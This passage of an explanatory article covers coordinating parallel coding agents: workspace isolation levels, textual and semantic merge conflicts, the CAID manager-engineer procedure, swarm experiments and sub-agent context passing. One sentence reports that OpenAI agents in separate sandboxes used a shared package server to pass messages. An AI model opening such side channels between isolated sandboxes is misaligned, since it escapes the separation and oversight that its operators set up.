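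Much of the startup delay comes from downloading and unpacking an image. *Readie* (2026) avoided this by restoring a snapshot of a running sandbox, which took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds. But someone has to choose the snapshot's contents in advance, and agents' needs are hard to predict. In 30.8% of 6,833 recorded sessions, agents loaded new packages after their first turn.

Prepared machines also go out of date. Husain (2026) reports in *Don't Build Agents, Build Environments* that the financial software company Ramp rebuilds its machine image every 30 minutes, citing a talk by an employee of the sandbox provider Modal. A new agent takes a ready machine, fetches the latest commits and starts work in under a second. That speed depends on frequent rebuilds and on keeping idle machines ready, so a team that runs three agents a week would probably do better to wait a minute for each.

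The table compares the five levels. Each container or virtual machine in it has its own clone, because a shared folder would still allow file collisions.

| Level | How to set it up | Collisions it prevents | What the agents still share | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft isolation | Assign files in the instructions | Overwritten files, if the agents comply | Folder, Git data, ports, databases, machine | Planning the division of files |
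| Worktree | One Git command per agent | Overwritten files, mixed commits, unexpected branch switches | History, branches, Git settings, stash, ports, databases, machine | A copy of the current files, package installation, clean-up |
| Full clone | Copy the repository for each agent | The same, plus clashes over Git settings and the stash | Ports, databases, machine | Space for the history, fetching and pushing |
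| Container | Build an image and start one container per agent | Also clashes over ports, temporary files and installed programs | Host kernel, processor, memory | Image storage and rebuilding |
| Virtual machine | Start a machine per agent, often from a snapshot | Also interference through a shared kernel | Physical hardware | Memory for each system, snapshots, ready machines |

### What separate machines still share

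Agents on separate virtual machines usually send their work to the same code-hosting site. If two of them choose the same branch name, the clash appears when the second one pushes. The site may also run the project's tests after each push, so ten agents that finish together wait in one queue for their results, however many machines they have.

Separate workspaces can also share a package server, from which agents download libraries while they work. A company may run its own server for internal packages, and if one agent can publish a faulty version there, the others may install it. Agents can also use such a server to pass messages, as a group of OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes did.

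Separate machines often use the same credentials. Docker keeps the keys for AI services on the host, where a proxy adds them to the agents' outgoing requests. The agents can't read the keys, but their requests all use the same account. By default, programs in the sandbox can also use, but not read, the host's SSH keys, which commonly give access to code-hosting sites and servers. Cognition says a session should have the permissions of the engineer who started it. All the sub-agents of one job may therefore be able to delete the same branches and change the same records.

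Docker's sandboxes can't connect directly to each other, but their outgoing traffic passes through the host's proxy, so a wrong proxy rule can cut off every agent at once. Agents can reach external tools through MCP, a standard for connecting models to software, and Docker runs certain local MCP servers on the host, outside the sandboxes. If two agents use such a server to edit the same file, running on separate machines doesn't prevent their edits from conflicting. Docker also shares a folder of skills, which are reusable instructions for agents, unless the user or the agent's configuration opts out.

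Model providers and code-hosting sites often apply rate limits, which cap the number of requests in a given period, to an account or key. Adding machines therefore doesn't raise the limit, and one agent that makes many requests can delay the others. Sen's assistant retries when a model provider reports that it has reached the limit, but stops after a set number of failures in a row. A sub-agent could fail this way even though nothing is wrong with its own work.

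### Choosing a level for the web shop

The choice depends on what the three agents change. Each needs its own copy of pricing.py, so soft isolation won't work. Worktrees are enough for the code because the agents work for one developer and have no reason to change the repository's settings.

The developer still has to separate the ports and databases. Each of the three worktrees can have its own .env file, which sets a different port (3001, 3002 or 3003) and a separate copy of the test database. B can then convert every price to cents without affecting A's coupon tests. This works only if the shop reads the port and database from .env. If the code hard-codes port 3000, the developer must change that line or use containers.

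Containers become more attractive as the shop adds services. Without them, if the shop ran a search engine, a mail server and a program that processes orders in the background, the developer would have to assign separate ports and storage to each service for each of the three agents. A container setup can start all the services for each agent from one description. The description takes longer to write, but the team can reuse it for the next job.

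Virtual machines would make sense if the agents had to run code from unknown sources or keep working for days after the developer turned off their laptop. They would also suit a company that ran the shop's agents on the same hardware as other customers' agents. For three short changes to a small shop, the extra protection isn't worth much.

At every level, the agents need separate accounts or simulated services for anything outside the machine. If all three use one test account at the payment provider, C may find A's discounted orders there and put them on its invoices.

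Good isolation also removes a warning sign. In the shared folder, A's coupon test failed when B changed the database, which at least showed that something was wrong. With separate databases, A's tests pass with prices in dollars and B's pass with prices in cents, and no test will reveal the mismatch until somebody combines the two versions of the shop.

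## Merging work done in isolation

Once A, B and C have finished in separate worktrees, the parent has three branches, none of which contains everything the owner asked for. Merging them reveals some of the conflicts that isolation postponed, but others stay hidden.

### Textual and semantic conflicts

To merge two branches, Git compares each with the last commit they have in common. If both changed the same lines in different ways, there is a textual conflict, and Git writes both versions into the file between markers and stops. For example, A and B will have a textual conflict in pricing.py if both rewrote the line that returns an order's total, A to subtract the discount and B to return cents.

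Git doesn't detect some conflicts. Suppose the owner also asked A for a welcome coupon worth $5. A's code in the new file coupons.py subtracts 5 from the price, which is correct on A's branch because prices there are in dollars and a $20 T-shirt has the price 20. On B's branch, prices are in cents, so the same T-shirt has the price 2000. B converted all the code that reads prices, but coupons.py didn't exist on that branch. Git merges the two branches without reporting a conflict. The shop calculates 2000 − 5 = 1995 cents, and the customer pays $19.95 instead of $15.00. The 10% coupon still works, because taking 10% off a price is the same calculation in dollars and cents.

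This is a semantic conflict, in which two changes merge cleanly but are wrong together. *Detecting Semantic Conflicts using Static Analysis* (2023) describes a typical case, where one developer's change breaks an assumption that another developer's code makes about something it reads. Here, A assumed that prices are in dollars. Researchers often look for interference instead, because a program can't easily determine what the developers intended. According to *RefFilter* (2025), two changes interfere if the merged program fails to preserve behaviour that either change established or that both left alone.

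Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, place build conflicts between these two kinds. For example, one branch might add a required argument to a function while the other adds a call without it. Git merges both changes, but a compiler rejects the result. The shop uses Python, which has no such compile step, so the error would appear only when that call runs.

Git's line-by-line comparison can also report a conflict between compatible edits, and *MergirafSemi* (2026) shows that it can make both this mistake and the opposite one, silently combining incompatible edits to one function. Some merge tools avoid both mistakes by parsing the code into a tree and comparing functions or statements. They would probably still miss the $5 coupon, since A and B changed different functions in different files. Merging edits while the agents are still writing doesn't solve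 this either. According to *CodeCRDT* (2025), it can't detect mismatched types or duplicate declarations.

### Changes that pass alone and fail together

Tests can reveal a semantic conflict if they run on the merged code and exercise both changes. A's own test may exercise only A's change. If it creates its own item with a price of 20, applies the coupon and checks that the result is 15, it passes before and after the merge. A test that orders the T-shirt from the converted database and checks that the payment is $15.00 would fail.

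Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, measured such failures by running one set of tests on each change alone and on the combination. If *F*<sub>1</sub> and *F*<sub>2</sub> are the tests that fail with each change alone, and *F*<sub>merged</sub> the tests that fail after the merge, they count the tests in

*F*<sub>merged</sub> \ (*F*<sub>1</sub> ∪ *F*<sub>2</sub>),

which are the failures that appear only in the combination.

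The researchers first tested 417 pairs of real pull requests from Django, a Python web framework. An agent solved the two tasks in each pair separately, starting from the same commit, and the researchers merged the results. Only one of 834 runs had a new failure. They then built harder cases around 12 of Django's helper functions. A script renamed a function, gave it another required argument or changed what it returned, while GPT-5.5, unaware of the change, wrote code that used the old version. The combined code failed in 105 of 108 runs (97%).

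Teams can't use either figure to estimate how often semantic conflicts will occur. People had already reviewed and merged the real pull requests, so they had probably made them compatible. The researchers had also discarded pairs with textual conflicts. In the constructed cases, the agent had to use a function that was about to change. Xia and colleagues warn that their failure rates don't describe everyday work. To measure the everyday rate, they would need records of parallel agents' work from before any review. The same caution applies to Mediratta and colleagues' paired tasks, which also involved the same code.

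A short message can prevent many of these failures. When GPT-5.5 received a description of the other change before writing its own, 89 of the 108 constructed runs (82%) worked. But the description was complete, and the change it described was already final. B could send A such a message only after choosing the new price format, and by then A might already have written the coupon.

A test that fails after a merge may already have been failing on one of the branches, so a parent should run the full test suite on each branch separately before blaming the merge. In the study, the researchers at first tested each change only with the tests for its own task, but tested the combination with both sets. Some changes had broken the other task's tests on their own, and these failures looked like conflicts. Nearly all the apparent conflicts in the real pull requests disappeared after the researchers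 ran every test in every condition and discarded the agents' edits to test files.

### How often agents' branches conflict

Textual conflicts are easier to count, because anyone with the two branches can repeat the merge. Xu and colleagues studied 33,596 pull requests by coding agents in 2,807 GitHub repositories. Of these, 79.4% were open at the same time as another agent's pull request. The researchers then test-merged one or two such pairs from each of several hundred repositories. Git reported a textual conflict in 19.8% of the 601 pairs from the same product, such as Codex, and in 41.7% of the 115 pairs from different products.

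That gap doesn't show that mixing products causes conflicts, since the repositories also differed. The same three researchers later compared both kinds of pair within 60 repositories. Conflict rates were 28.3% for pairs from the same product and 43.3% for pairs from different products, but this difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.078).

More than half of the conflicts were competing edits to the same part of a file. In 26.8%, one agent had changed a file that the other had deleted, and in 15.1%, both had created a file with the same name but different contents. Choosing between versions line by line won't resolve the last two kinds, because the agents' changes conflict over which files the project should have.

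A branch can also conflict with main, which keeps changing while the agent works. *AgenticFlict* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) simulated merging 107,026 unmerged agent pull requests and found conflicts in 27.67%. The rate is probably lower across all agent pull requests, because conflicts are one reason pull requests go unmerged. The conflict rate rose with the size of the change, from about 10% at around two lines to nearly 30% at around 25 lines. Small, frequent merges therefore seem safer than large ones, although small changes may also be simpler in other ways.

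Human programmers also have trouble merging work done separately. *BDCI* (2017) cites an earlier study in which 24% of merges in open-source projects led to textual conflicts, build problems or failed tests, and another that found rates from 34% to 54% in four projects. *Early Detection of Collaboration Conflicts and Risks* (Brun, Holmes and colleagues, 2013) studied nine open-source systems and also found that conflicts often appeared later, as build and test failures. Because these studies measured different things, comparing them can't show whether agents conflict more often than people.

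### The chance that two agents edit the same file

A simple calculation shows why the risk grows so quickly with the number of agents. Suppose a project has *F* files and each of *n* agents edits *k* of them, chosen at random. Each file that one agent edits has a chance of *k*/*F* of being among another agent's files, so two agents share *k*²/*F* files on average. With 500 files and five edits each, that is 25/500, or 0.05. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of agents, and if overlaps are rare and roughly independent, the probability of at least one is

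*P* ≈ 1 − exp(−*n*(*n* − 1)*k*²/2*F*).

This gives about 5% for two agents, 26% for four, and 89% for ten. The number of pairs rises much faster than the number of agents, from 6 with four agents to 45 with ten. Larger tasks also raise the risk. If each of the four agents edits ten files instead of five, the estimate rises from 26% to 70%.

Real edits overlap more often than random ones because they cluster in certain files. Almost every new feature in a web application needs an entry in the same few files, such as the list of pages, the settings or the list of installed packages. Suppose each agent edits five files, one from a group of 10 popular files and four from the remaining 490. The chance that at least two of four agents edit the same file then rises from 26% to about 59%. With ten agents, an overlap is almost certain.

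In *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents*, Subramanian, Xu and Karthik (2026) examined 577,045 pairs of agent pull requests that were open at the same time. In 7.38% of the pairs, both pull requests changed at least one of the same files. The most frequently shared files included README.md, which usually introduces a project, and package.json, which lists the packages of a JavaScript project. Of the overlapping pairs, 65.0% shared exactly one file, and about a third shared only files such as documentation and settings.

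Overlaps are often harmless because Git can combine changes to different parts of a file. Subramanian and colleagues replayed 5,936 pairs in which both changes had been accepted and shared a source file, and 21.1% of the pairs had a textual conflict. The formula therefore overstates the chance of a textual conflict, even where it understates the chance of an overlap.

Branches can conflict even when the agents edited no file in common. This happened in 79 of the 167 textual conflicts (47.3%) in the trial merges described above. The cause is that the two branches started from different versions of main. Suppose one agent starts on Monday and another on Wednesday, and someone changes the settings file on main on Tuesday. The Wednesday branch contains that change, although its agent never opened the file. If the Monday agent also edited the settings file, merging the two branches can produce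 a conflict. The researchers managed to rebuild 48 of the 79 pairs from a common starting point, and all 48 then merged cleanly. Some of the older branches would probably have conflicted with main anyway, but the data aren't enough to determine how many.

A parent that starts all its sub-agents from the same commit avoids this problem, at least in the first round. It also has little reason to predict textual conflicts from lists of files, because Git can compute a trial merge without changing any files. This took a median of 0.02 seconds in the researchers' logs, so checking all 45 pairs of branches from ten agents would take about a second.

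### CAID, a merge procedure for agents

*Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, by Jiayi Geng and Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University, describes a system of manager and engineer agents called Centralized Asynchronous Isolated Delegation (CAID). CAID's full procedure is as follows.

1. The manager explores the project, gets it into a state that runs, adds empty versions of missing functions where necessary, and commits this to main.
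2. It draws a dependency graph, in which every task is a point and an arrow from one task to another means that the second needs the first.
3. It works out the ready set. A task is ready once every task it depends on is finished and merged into main.
4. It assigns ready tasks to the engineers, giving files that depend on each other to the same engineer. Every engineer gets a worktree based on main and written instructions with the files, functions and dependencies.
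5. Each engineer writes the code, runs the relevant tests, repairs what fails and commits the result.
6. The manager tries to merge the commit into main. If Git reports a textual conflict, the commit goes back to the engineer who wrote it. That engineer fetches the latest main, resolves the conflict and submits again.
7. After a successful merge, the manager updates the graph and assigns the next ready task. The work ends when all tasks are finished or the agents reach a limit on their steps.

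Because the web shop's tasks depend on each other, the first ready set would contain only B's task, the next only A's and the last only C's, so the agents would work one at a time. The parent could let some of the work run in parallel by settling the price format itself. If it first commits a shared function for reading a price in cents, A can write the coupon with that function while B converts the rest of the shop.

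The graph protects against semantic conflicts only if it includes the right dependencies. For one set of tasks, the manager started from the import statements, which show what code each file uses from other files. If A's coupons.py received a price as a plain number and imported nothing from B's files, the manager would see no dependency between them.

Returning a conflict to its author makes sense because the author knows what its change should do, but it may know little about the other change. In pricing.py, the merged shop needs a line that subtracts the discount and returns cents, and neither A's line nor B's does both. Subramanian and colleagues examined how projects had reconciled 1,469 conflicting passages in agents' pull requests. The final code matched the later pull request in 49.6% of cases and the earlier one in 28.4%. A tool that always picked the best of the earlier version,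 the later version and both together would still have missed the final code in 23.8% of cases.

In an example from *The Specification Gap* (2026), two agents wrote parts of a program that handles students, courses and scores, but stored the data in incompatible ways. A merging agent with the full description of the program produced code that passed 96.8% of the tests. Another merging agent had an accurate list of the conflicts but only the names and inputs of the functions, and its code passed 2 of 31 tests. This is one example, but it suggests that a parent should tell A what B's change is for when it asks A to resolve their conflict.

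### CAID's results

Geng and Neubig tested CAID on two sets of long tasks. In Commit0-Lite, agents fill in the missing function bodies of 16 Python libraries and are scored on the share of tests that pass. In PaperBench, agents write code to reproduce 20 research papers, and another model grades the code. CAID used four engineers on Commit0-Lite and two on PaperBench. The researchers compared it with a single agent and with the same team under soft isolation. The table shows the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the average number of steps per run, summed across all agents.

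| Arrangement | Commit0-Lite score | Steps | PaperBench score | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 53.1% | 85 | 57.2% | 67 |
| Team with soft isolation | 56.1% | 336 | 55.5% | 190 |
| Team with worktrees (CAID) | 59.1% | 313 | 63.3% | 168 |

Worktrees did better than soft isolation in a shared folder on both benchmarks. The gap was larger on PaperBench, where the team in a shared folder did slightly worse than the single agent. The researchers attribute this to the tasks, since Commit0-Lite provides existing files that the manager can divide among the engineers, while on PaperBench the manager has to infer a plan from the paper. The comparison between worktrees and a shared folder is the fairest in the study because the team in worktrees took slightly fewer steps.

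But the three-point gap on Commit0-Lite could easily be luck. On a library called minitorch, one CAID run passed 8.7% of the tests and another passed 34.3%, mainly because the manager in the first run never assigned a file that much of the library needs. A difference that large on one library changes the 16-library average by 1.6 points. The study's statistical tests compare CAID only with the single agent.

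The abstract reports gains of 25.6 points on PaperBench and 14.7 on Commit0 over a single agent. Both gains are for MiniMax 2.5, which had the lowest single-agent score on each benchmark.

| Model | Commit0-Lite, single agent to CAID | PaperBench, single agent to CAID |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.1 to 59.1 (+6.0) | 57.2 to 63.3 (+6.1) |
| GLM 4.7 | 42.9 to 46.5 (+3.6) | 38.0 to 45.4 (+7.4) |
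| MiniMax 2.5 | 42.3 to 57.0 (+14.7) | 10.5 to 36.1 (+25.6) |

The single MiniMax agent scored zero on 13 of the 20 papers, so part of MiniMax's large gain may come from having several agents, at least one of which produces something to grade. With Claude, the gain is about six points on each set, and the single agent did better on 7 of the 20 papers. Anthropic has since released more capable models, which may gain less from a team or manage one better.

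The step limits were also unequal. The single agent could take 100 steps, while the manager could take 50 and each engineer 80, with two rounds of work. To check whether this explained the gains, Geng and Neubig let a single agent take up to 200 steps. Its scores barely improved, and Claude's fell on PaperBench. This rules out the explanation that one agent only needed more time in the same conversation, but the extra steps might still have helped if used differently. A fairer comparison would have several single agents attempt the whole task separately and use a test suite to choose the best result, but the study doesn't include one.

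The team was slower and more expensive. With Claude on Commit0-Lite, the average run took 26 minutes instead of 12 and cost more than four times as much. On PaperBench it took 35 minutes instead of 30 and cost about twice as much. GLM and MiniMax also took longer with CAID on both sets.

On Commit0-Lite, scores rose when the number of engineers increased from two to four, but fell with eight. For the library simpy, the share of passing tests dropped from 92.1% with four engineers to 44.3% with eight. The manager of four had given each engineer separate files, while the manager of eight gave several engineers different functions in the same file, events.py, so their branches contained competing changes to it. On PaperBench, using more than two engineers increased cost and time but barely raised scores.

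### Why sequential merging limits speed

CAID's engineers work at the same time, but the manager merges their commits one after another. Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, gives the cost of such a bottleneck. If a share *s* of a job has to happen in sequence and *n* agents divide the rest equally, the speed-up is

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*).

Suppose planning, merging and the final tests make up 20% of a job. Four agents then finish 2.5 times as fast as one, and eight agents 3.3 times as fast. Adding more agents can never make the job more than five times as fast, because the sequential 20% still takes as long as before.

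The four agents in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* achieved a speed-up of 3.2 to 3.9, close to the ideal of 4, because each branch was a separate attempt and the system never had to merge them into one program. That speed-up corresponds to about 1% to 8% of the work being sequential.

Merging limits the speedup more than the law predicts, because the sequential part grows with the number of branches. Suppose the coding would take one agent 80 minutes, a team splits it evenly and finishes together, and the branches are then merged and tested one at a time, at five minutes each. Two agents need 40 + 10 = 50 minutes, four need 20 + 20 = 40, and eight need 10 + 40 = 50, so eight agents are slower than four. Git's own part of each merge takes a fraction of a second, and the rest of the time is spent running tests, repairing conflicts and reviewing.

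Amdahl's law can't explain why CAID was slower than a single agent, because the law assumes a fixed amount of work and so never predicts a slowdown. On Commit0-Lite, the team with Claude took 313 steps, nearly four times the single agent's 85. If four engineers split those steps equally, each would take about as many as the single agent, not counting any time spent waiting for merges.

Skipping checks saves time but lowers quality. Geng and Neubig tested this on eight of the Commit0-Lite libraries by comparing a manager that reviewed every engineer's work before merging with engineers who checked only their own. The manager's review raised the average score from 55.1% to 60.2% but lengthened the run from 37 minutes to 61.

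A parent can also avoid some merges by delaying tasks that are likely to touch the same files. Subramanian and colleagues simulated this with 19,397 past pull requests from 97 repositories. Handling the pull requests one at a time removed every overlap but typically increased the total time by 167%. A scheduler given a list of the files each pull request would change could remove every overlap while adding 33% to the total time. A realistic scheduler, which had to predict those files from information available at the start, removed about 92% of the overlaps and added 65%. The simulation assumed that agents would have written the same code after a delay, and it counted shared files rather than actual conflicts.

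### Building a game with up to 80 agents

CAID had one manager and at most eight engineers. Anthropic tried larger groups, or swarms, of 10 to 80 agents, and gave each swarm 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all shared a repository and a forum. Some swarms received only a general instruction to form teams and work together. Others had prescribed teams, such as programmers and play testers, or a chief executive agent who assigned the work. These differences in organisation hardly affected the results.

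The choice of model mattered more. Anthropic found that the share of pull requests the agents had merged by the end fell as the swarms grew, most steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, these two models opened 876 and 980 pull requests but closed few of them. Their agents worked on the same files, so the pull requests often conflicted and the agents abandoned them. Newer models merged most of the pull requests they opened.

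Anthropic also measured how much the agents shared code. For each file an agent worked on, it took the proportion written by other agents. It then averaged these proportions, giving more weight to files in which the agent had written a larger part. Suppose agent A wrote all of coupons.py and 20% of pricing.py. Other agents wrote none of coupons.py and 80% of pricing.py, so A's score is

(1.0 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (1.0 + 0.2) ≈ 0.13.

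If A had instead written 20% of each of two files, its score would be 0.8. An agent that never works on a file with others scores zero.

By this measure, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mostly by staying out of each other's files. The typical agent wrote nearly all the code in the files it worked on. Only Sonnet 5 had both a high share of merged pull requests and relatively high code sharing.

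CAID's manager tries to keep agents in separate files, so working that way isn't necessarily a failure. It prevents textual conflicts and leaves the agents less to reconcile. But it can't prevent an error like the one with the $19.95 T-shirt, which can occur without a shared file, and it becomes impractical when several features must change the same central code.

The share of pull requests that were merged is also a poor measure of the software's quality. All the swarms produced bad games, with incomprehensible interfaces and a pace that human players couldn't follow. Anthropic attributes this to the models' poor taste in games and their need for human direction, so better merging alone would probably not have made the games good.

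## How much of the parent's context a sub-agent should see

The web shop charged $19.95 for a $15.00 T-shirt because agent A wrote the coupon without knowing that agent B was changing the price format. One more sentence in A's instructions could have prevented this, but the parent would have had to know which sentence A needed. The parent could instead have given A everything it had read, but A would then have received a lot of text unrelated to coupons, along with any mistakes in it.

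| What the parent passes on | What the sub-agent lacks | Cost in tokens | Errors it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short brief | Everything the parent didn't mention | Lowest at the start, but the sub-agent may search again for what the parent already knew | Misread tasks, repeated work |
| A summary of the relevant history | Details the parent thought unimportant | Low, plus the tokens the parent spends writing it | Decisions based on a wrong or incomplete summary |
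| A shared plan file | Reasons and decisions that nobody wrote down | Low, since all agents read the same short text | Work based on an outdated plan |
| A full copy of the context | Whatever the parent and the other agents do afterwards | Highest, because the model processes the whole history at every step | Old mistakes carried over, important details overlooked |

### Briefs and summaries

An ordinary Claude Code sub-agent starts with a brief but, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, without the notes that Claude Code keeps between sessions. The built-in sub-agents for searching code and planning also skip the project's main instruction files to save time and money. If those files contain a rule such as "ignore the vendor/ directory", whoever delegates the task has to repeat it.

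Some systems deliberately keep a sub-agent's brief short. In *Hermes* (2026), which splits up long reasoning problems, a sub-agent sees only the part of the problem its parent assigned. The parent sees only short reports, which leaves room in its context for several rounds of delegation. This works for a calculation that the parent can state completely in a few lines, but changes to an existing program usually depend on more context than a short brief can hold.

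*SearchSwarm* (2026) describes how web-research sub-agents tend to search aimlessly or look up facts the main agent has already confirmed when their brief contains only a simple instruction. The system therefore requires the main agent to write the brief as if to a colleague who has just joined, explaining why the subtask matters, what the main agent has established, what is still uncertain and which approaches it has ruled out. Soldani adds practical items such as the files and tools the sub-agent may use, the criteria for success, and when it should stop and report uncertainty. CAID's manager also lists the files, functions and dependencies for each engineer.

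A brief for agent A could read as follows:

> Add coupons to the checkout. Another agent is changing all prices from dollars to whole cents, so get prices only through the shared function read_price_cents. A third agent is adding invoices that show the discount, so save the discount separately with each order. The owner doesn't want coupons to reduce shipping costs. If you need to change pricing.py, report back first.

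This takes about a hundred tokens, but the parent has to identify the connections between the three tasks before it writes the brief. If it misses the fact that the invoices will show the discount, A won't have that information either.

*AOrchestra* (2026) compared three ways of passing context on 50 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and other tools. Sub-agents received only an instruction, the main agent's entire context, or the parts of that context that the main agent selected for the task. Sub-agents given selected context scored highest. Those with only an instruction lacked important details from earlier steps, while those with the entire context often received irrelevant material. With 50 tasks, each one counts for two percentage points, so small differences could be luck.

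A sub-agent can also receive the parent's history as something to search. In *Harness as a Language* (2026), the harness stores the history in a program variable and passes it on with each delegation. One test question was about protocol names from lectures in a fictional world. The agent searched the inherited history, found the right lectures and answered correctly. An agent in another system, which had no such variable, didn't identify the question as a test of its memory and answered incorrectly from general knowledge. This approach keeps the starting context short without discarding any history, but it helps only if the agent searches it.

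### Plan files

Agents can also read a common file that records the goal, the decisions so far and who is doing what. In Claude Code, the project's instruction files come closest to this, because most sub-agents load them at the start. If the parent writes "all prices are in whole cents" in one of these files before it starts A, B and C, it doesn't need to repeat the rule in three briefs.

The file helps less with decisions that agents make later. Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching* notes that edits to these instruction files don't take effect during a session. If B changed the price format and recorded it there, A and C would have to open the file themselves to find out. Until they did, they would be working from outdated information, as C did with pricing.py.

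### What a full copy costs

A Claude Code fork inherits the parent's conversation, system prompt, tools and model. Fork mode has been on by default since version 2.1.302, so Claude can start a fork without the user asking.

A model processes its whole context at every step, so the inherited text adds to the cost of each step a fork takes. Prompt caching reduces this cost because the provider stores the results of processing the beginning of a context and charges less for that text when a later request begins with it. A fork begins with the same text as its parent, so it can use the parent's cache from its first step.

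Suppose the parent's context contains *H* tokens, the sub-agent takes *T* steps, and a cached token costs a fraction *r* of the normal price. The inherited text then costs a fork *rHT* over the whole job. A fresh sub-agent that has to read *R* tokens of background pays the full price once and the cached price after that, or *R*(1 + *r*(*T* − 1)). The fork is cheaper if

*R*/*H* > *rT* / (1 + *r*(*T* − 1)).

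If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price and the job takes 20 steps, the right-hand side is about 0.69. With a parent context of 100,000 tokens, a fork saves money only if a fresh sub-agent would have to read more than about 69,000 tokens of background. For a five-step job, the threshold is about 36,000. These thresholds leave out the time a fresh sub-agent spends finding the background. Agent A needs pricing.py, a few related files and the brief above, so a fork would be expensive.

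Much of a long context may be irrelevant to the current step. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) estimated how much unneeded history adds to the cost of running agents. A model marked which earlier steps each step depended on, and the researchers recalculated the cost as if each subtask had carried only that history. Input tokens would have fallen by 8% in the shortest tasks and 33% in the longest, and costs by 2% to 30%. The estimate covers only tokens and money, so agents might still do worse without some of the text the model marked as unnecessary.

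### How copied context spreads mistakes and crowds out details

When a parent has drawn a wrong conclusion, every fork receives it. *The Delegation Danger Band* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) measured this with small open models. In one task, a parent adds up purchases by category. Groceries lead at first, and the parent writes that down. Later purchases bring dining to $115, against $70 for groceries, and the parent writes a corrected note. A sub-agent then has to name the category with the highest total. It always receives the full list of purchases, so it could work out the answer itself.

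The researchers gave the sub-agent the list alone, the list with the correct note, or the list with the correct note and up to 32 copies of the outdated one. They call the gain in accuracy from the correct note *B*, and the loss from adding the outdated copies *P*. The net effect of inheriting everything, compared with a fresh start, is then

Δ = *B* − *P*.

The table shows the results for four sizes of the Qwen3 model with 32 outdated copies, averaged over this task and a counting task.

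| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy with a fresh start | *B* (points) | *P* (points) | Δ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 53% | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 1.7 billion | 66% | 31 | 50 | −19 |
| 4 billion | 82% | 18 | 3 | +15 |
| 8 billion | 85% | 15 | 2 | +13 |

The two larger models seem unaffected by the outdated notes, but only because they could compare them with the corrected one. Without the corrected note, the largest model's accuracy fell from 84% to 6%, although it still had the full list of purchases. A fork could face the same situation if the parent starts it before discovering a mistake. The fork then has the wrong conclusion and never sees the correction unless the parent sends it.

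Averaged over the four models, accuracy was 94.8% with only the correct note, 73.7% with a full copy of the parent's context and 71.5% with a fresh start. The 94.8% is a best case because the researchers chose the note knowing it was correct, and a real parent would sometimes choose a wrong one. These models are also much smaller than those in commercial coding agents, and few parents repeat an outdated conclusion 32 times. On two existing question sets, no model did significantly worse with a full copy than with a fresh start, although choosing the right note improved accuracy over a full copy by 10 points on one set and 7 on the other.

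Correct but irrelevant text can do harm too. A language model uses a calculation called attention to decide how much each token in its context should influence the next one. Each token *i* receives a score *s*<sub>*i*</sub>, and its weight is

*w*<sub>*i*</sub> = exp(*s*<sub>*i*</sub>) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*s*<sub>*j*</sub>).

The weights add up to one, so adding text takes weight away from the rest. Suppose an important token counts 1,000 times as much as an ordinary one. It gets half the total weight among 1,000 ordinary tokens, but only 1% among 99,000. Real models repeat this calculation many times in parallel and can learn to give relevant text a much higher score, but their answers still tend to get worse in long contexts, a problem known as context rot.

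### Cognition's argument against parallel agents

Even a perfect copy of the parent's context covers only what happened before the split. This is the core of the argument in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025), which Cognition published on 12 June 2025. Its example is a parent that has to build a clone of Flappy Bird, a game in which the player guides a bird between green pipes. One sub-agent builds the moving background with the pipes, and another builds the bird.

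In Yan's first version, the sub-agents receive only their own subtasks. One misunderstands its subtask and builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros. The other makes a bird that doesn't look like part of a game and moves nothing like the one in the original game. The parent is left with two pieces that don't fit together. Giving both sub-agents the original request might not be enough, because in real use the parent has often talked with the user for some time and looked things up before dividing the work. Yan's first principle is therefore to share the full record of what agents have done, not just individual messages.

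In the second version, both sub-agents have that record and know which game they are building. They still produce a bird and a background in different visual styles because neither can see what the other is drawing. Yan's second principle is that actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions lead to bad results. An agent that draws a pixelated bird has chosen a style for the game, even if nobody asked it to. With its $5 coupon in the shop, A also implicitly decided that prices are in dollars.

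Yan concludes that developers should by default rule out any design that breaks either principle. The simplest alternative is a single agent with one continuous context. For jobs too long for that, he suggests a separate model that compresses the history into key events and decisions. Cognition had fine-tuned a smaller model to do this, but Yan warns that the compression is hard to get right. He also considers letting agents discuss their decisions while they work, but judges that agents in 2025 couldn't do this reliably enough.

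Yan's article presents the principles as lessons from building Devin and contains no measurements. Mediratta and colleagues' experiment with paired tasks later provided some support, at least for tasks that affect the same code. But a parent can prevent some conflicts by making the decisions before it splits the work. The game's parent could choose a visual style, and the shop's parent could choose the price format. This works as long as the parent can foresee what the sub-agents will have to decide.

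### Anthropic's research system

One day after Yan's article, Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) described a product built in the way he had advised against. In it, several Claude agents answer a question by searching the web and other sources. The lead agent first makes a plan and saves it outside its context, because the system cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens. It then starts sub-agents, usually three to five, which search different parts of the topic at the same time. Each works in its own context and returns its findings to the lead agent, which compares them, orders more searches if necessary and writes the report. Another agent adds the citations.

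A team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 sub-agents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal test of research questions. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided the companies among its members and found the answers, while the single agent searched one company after another and failed.

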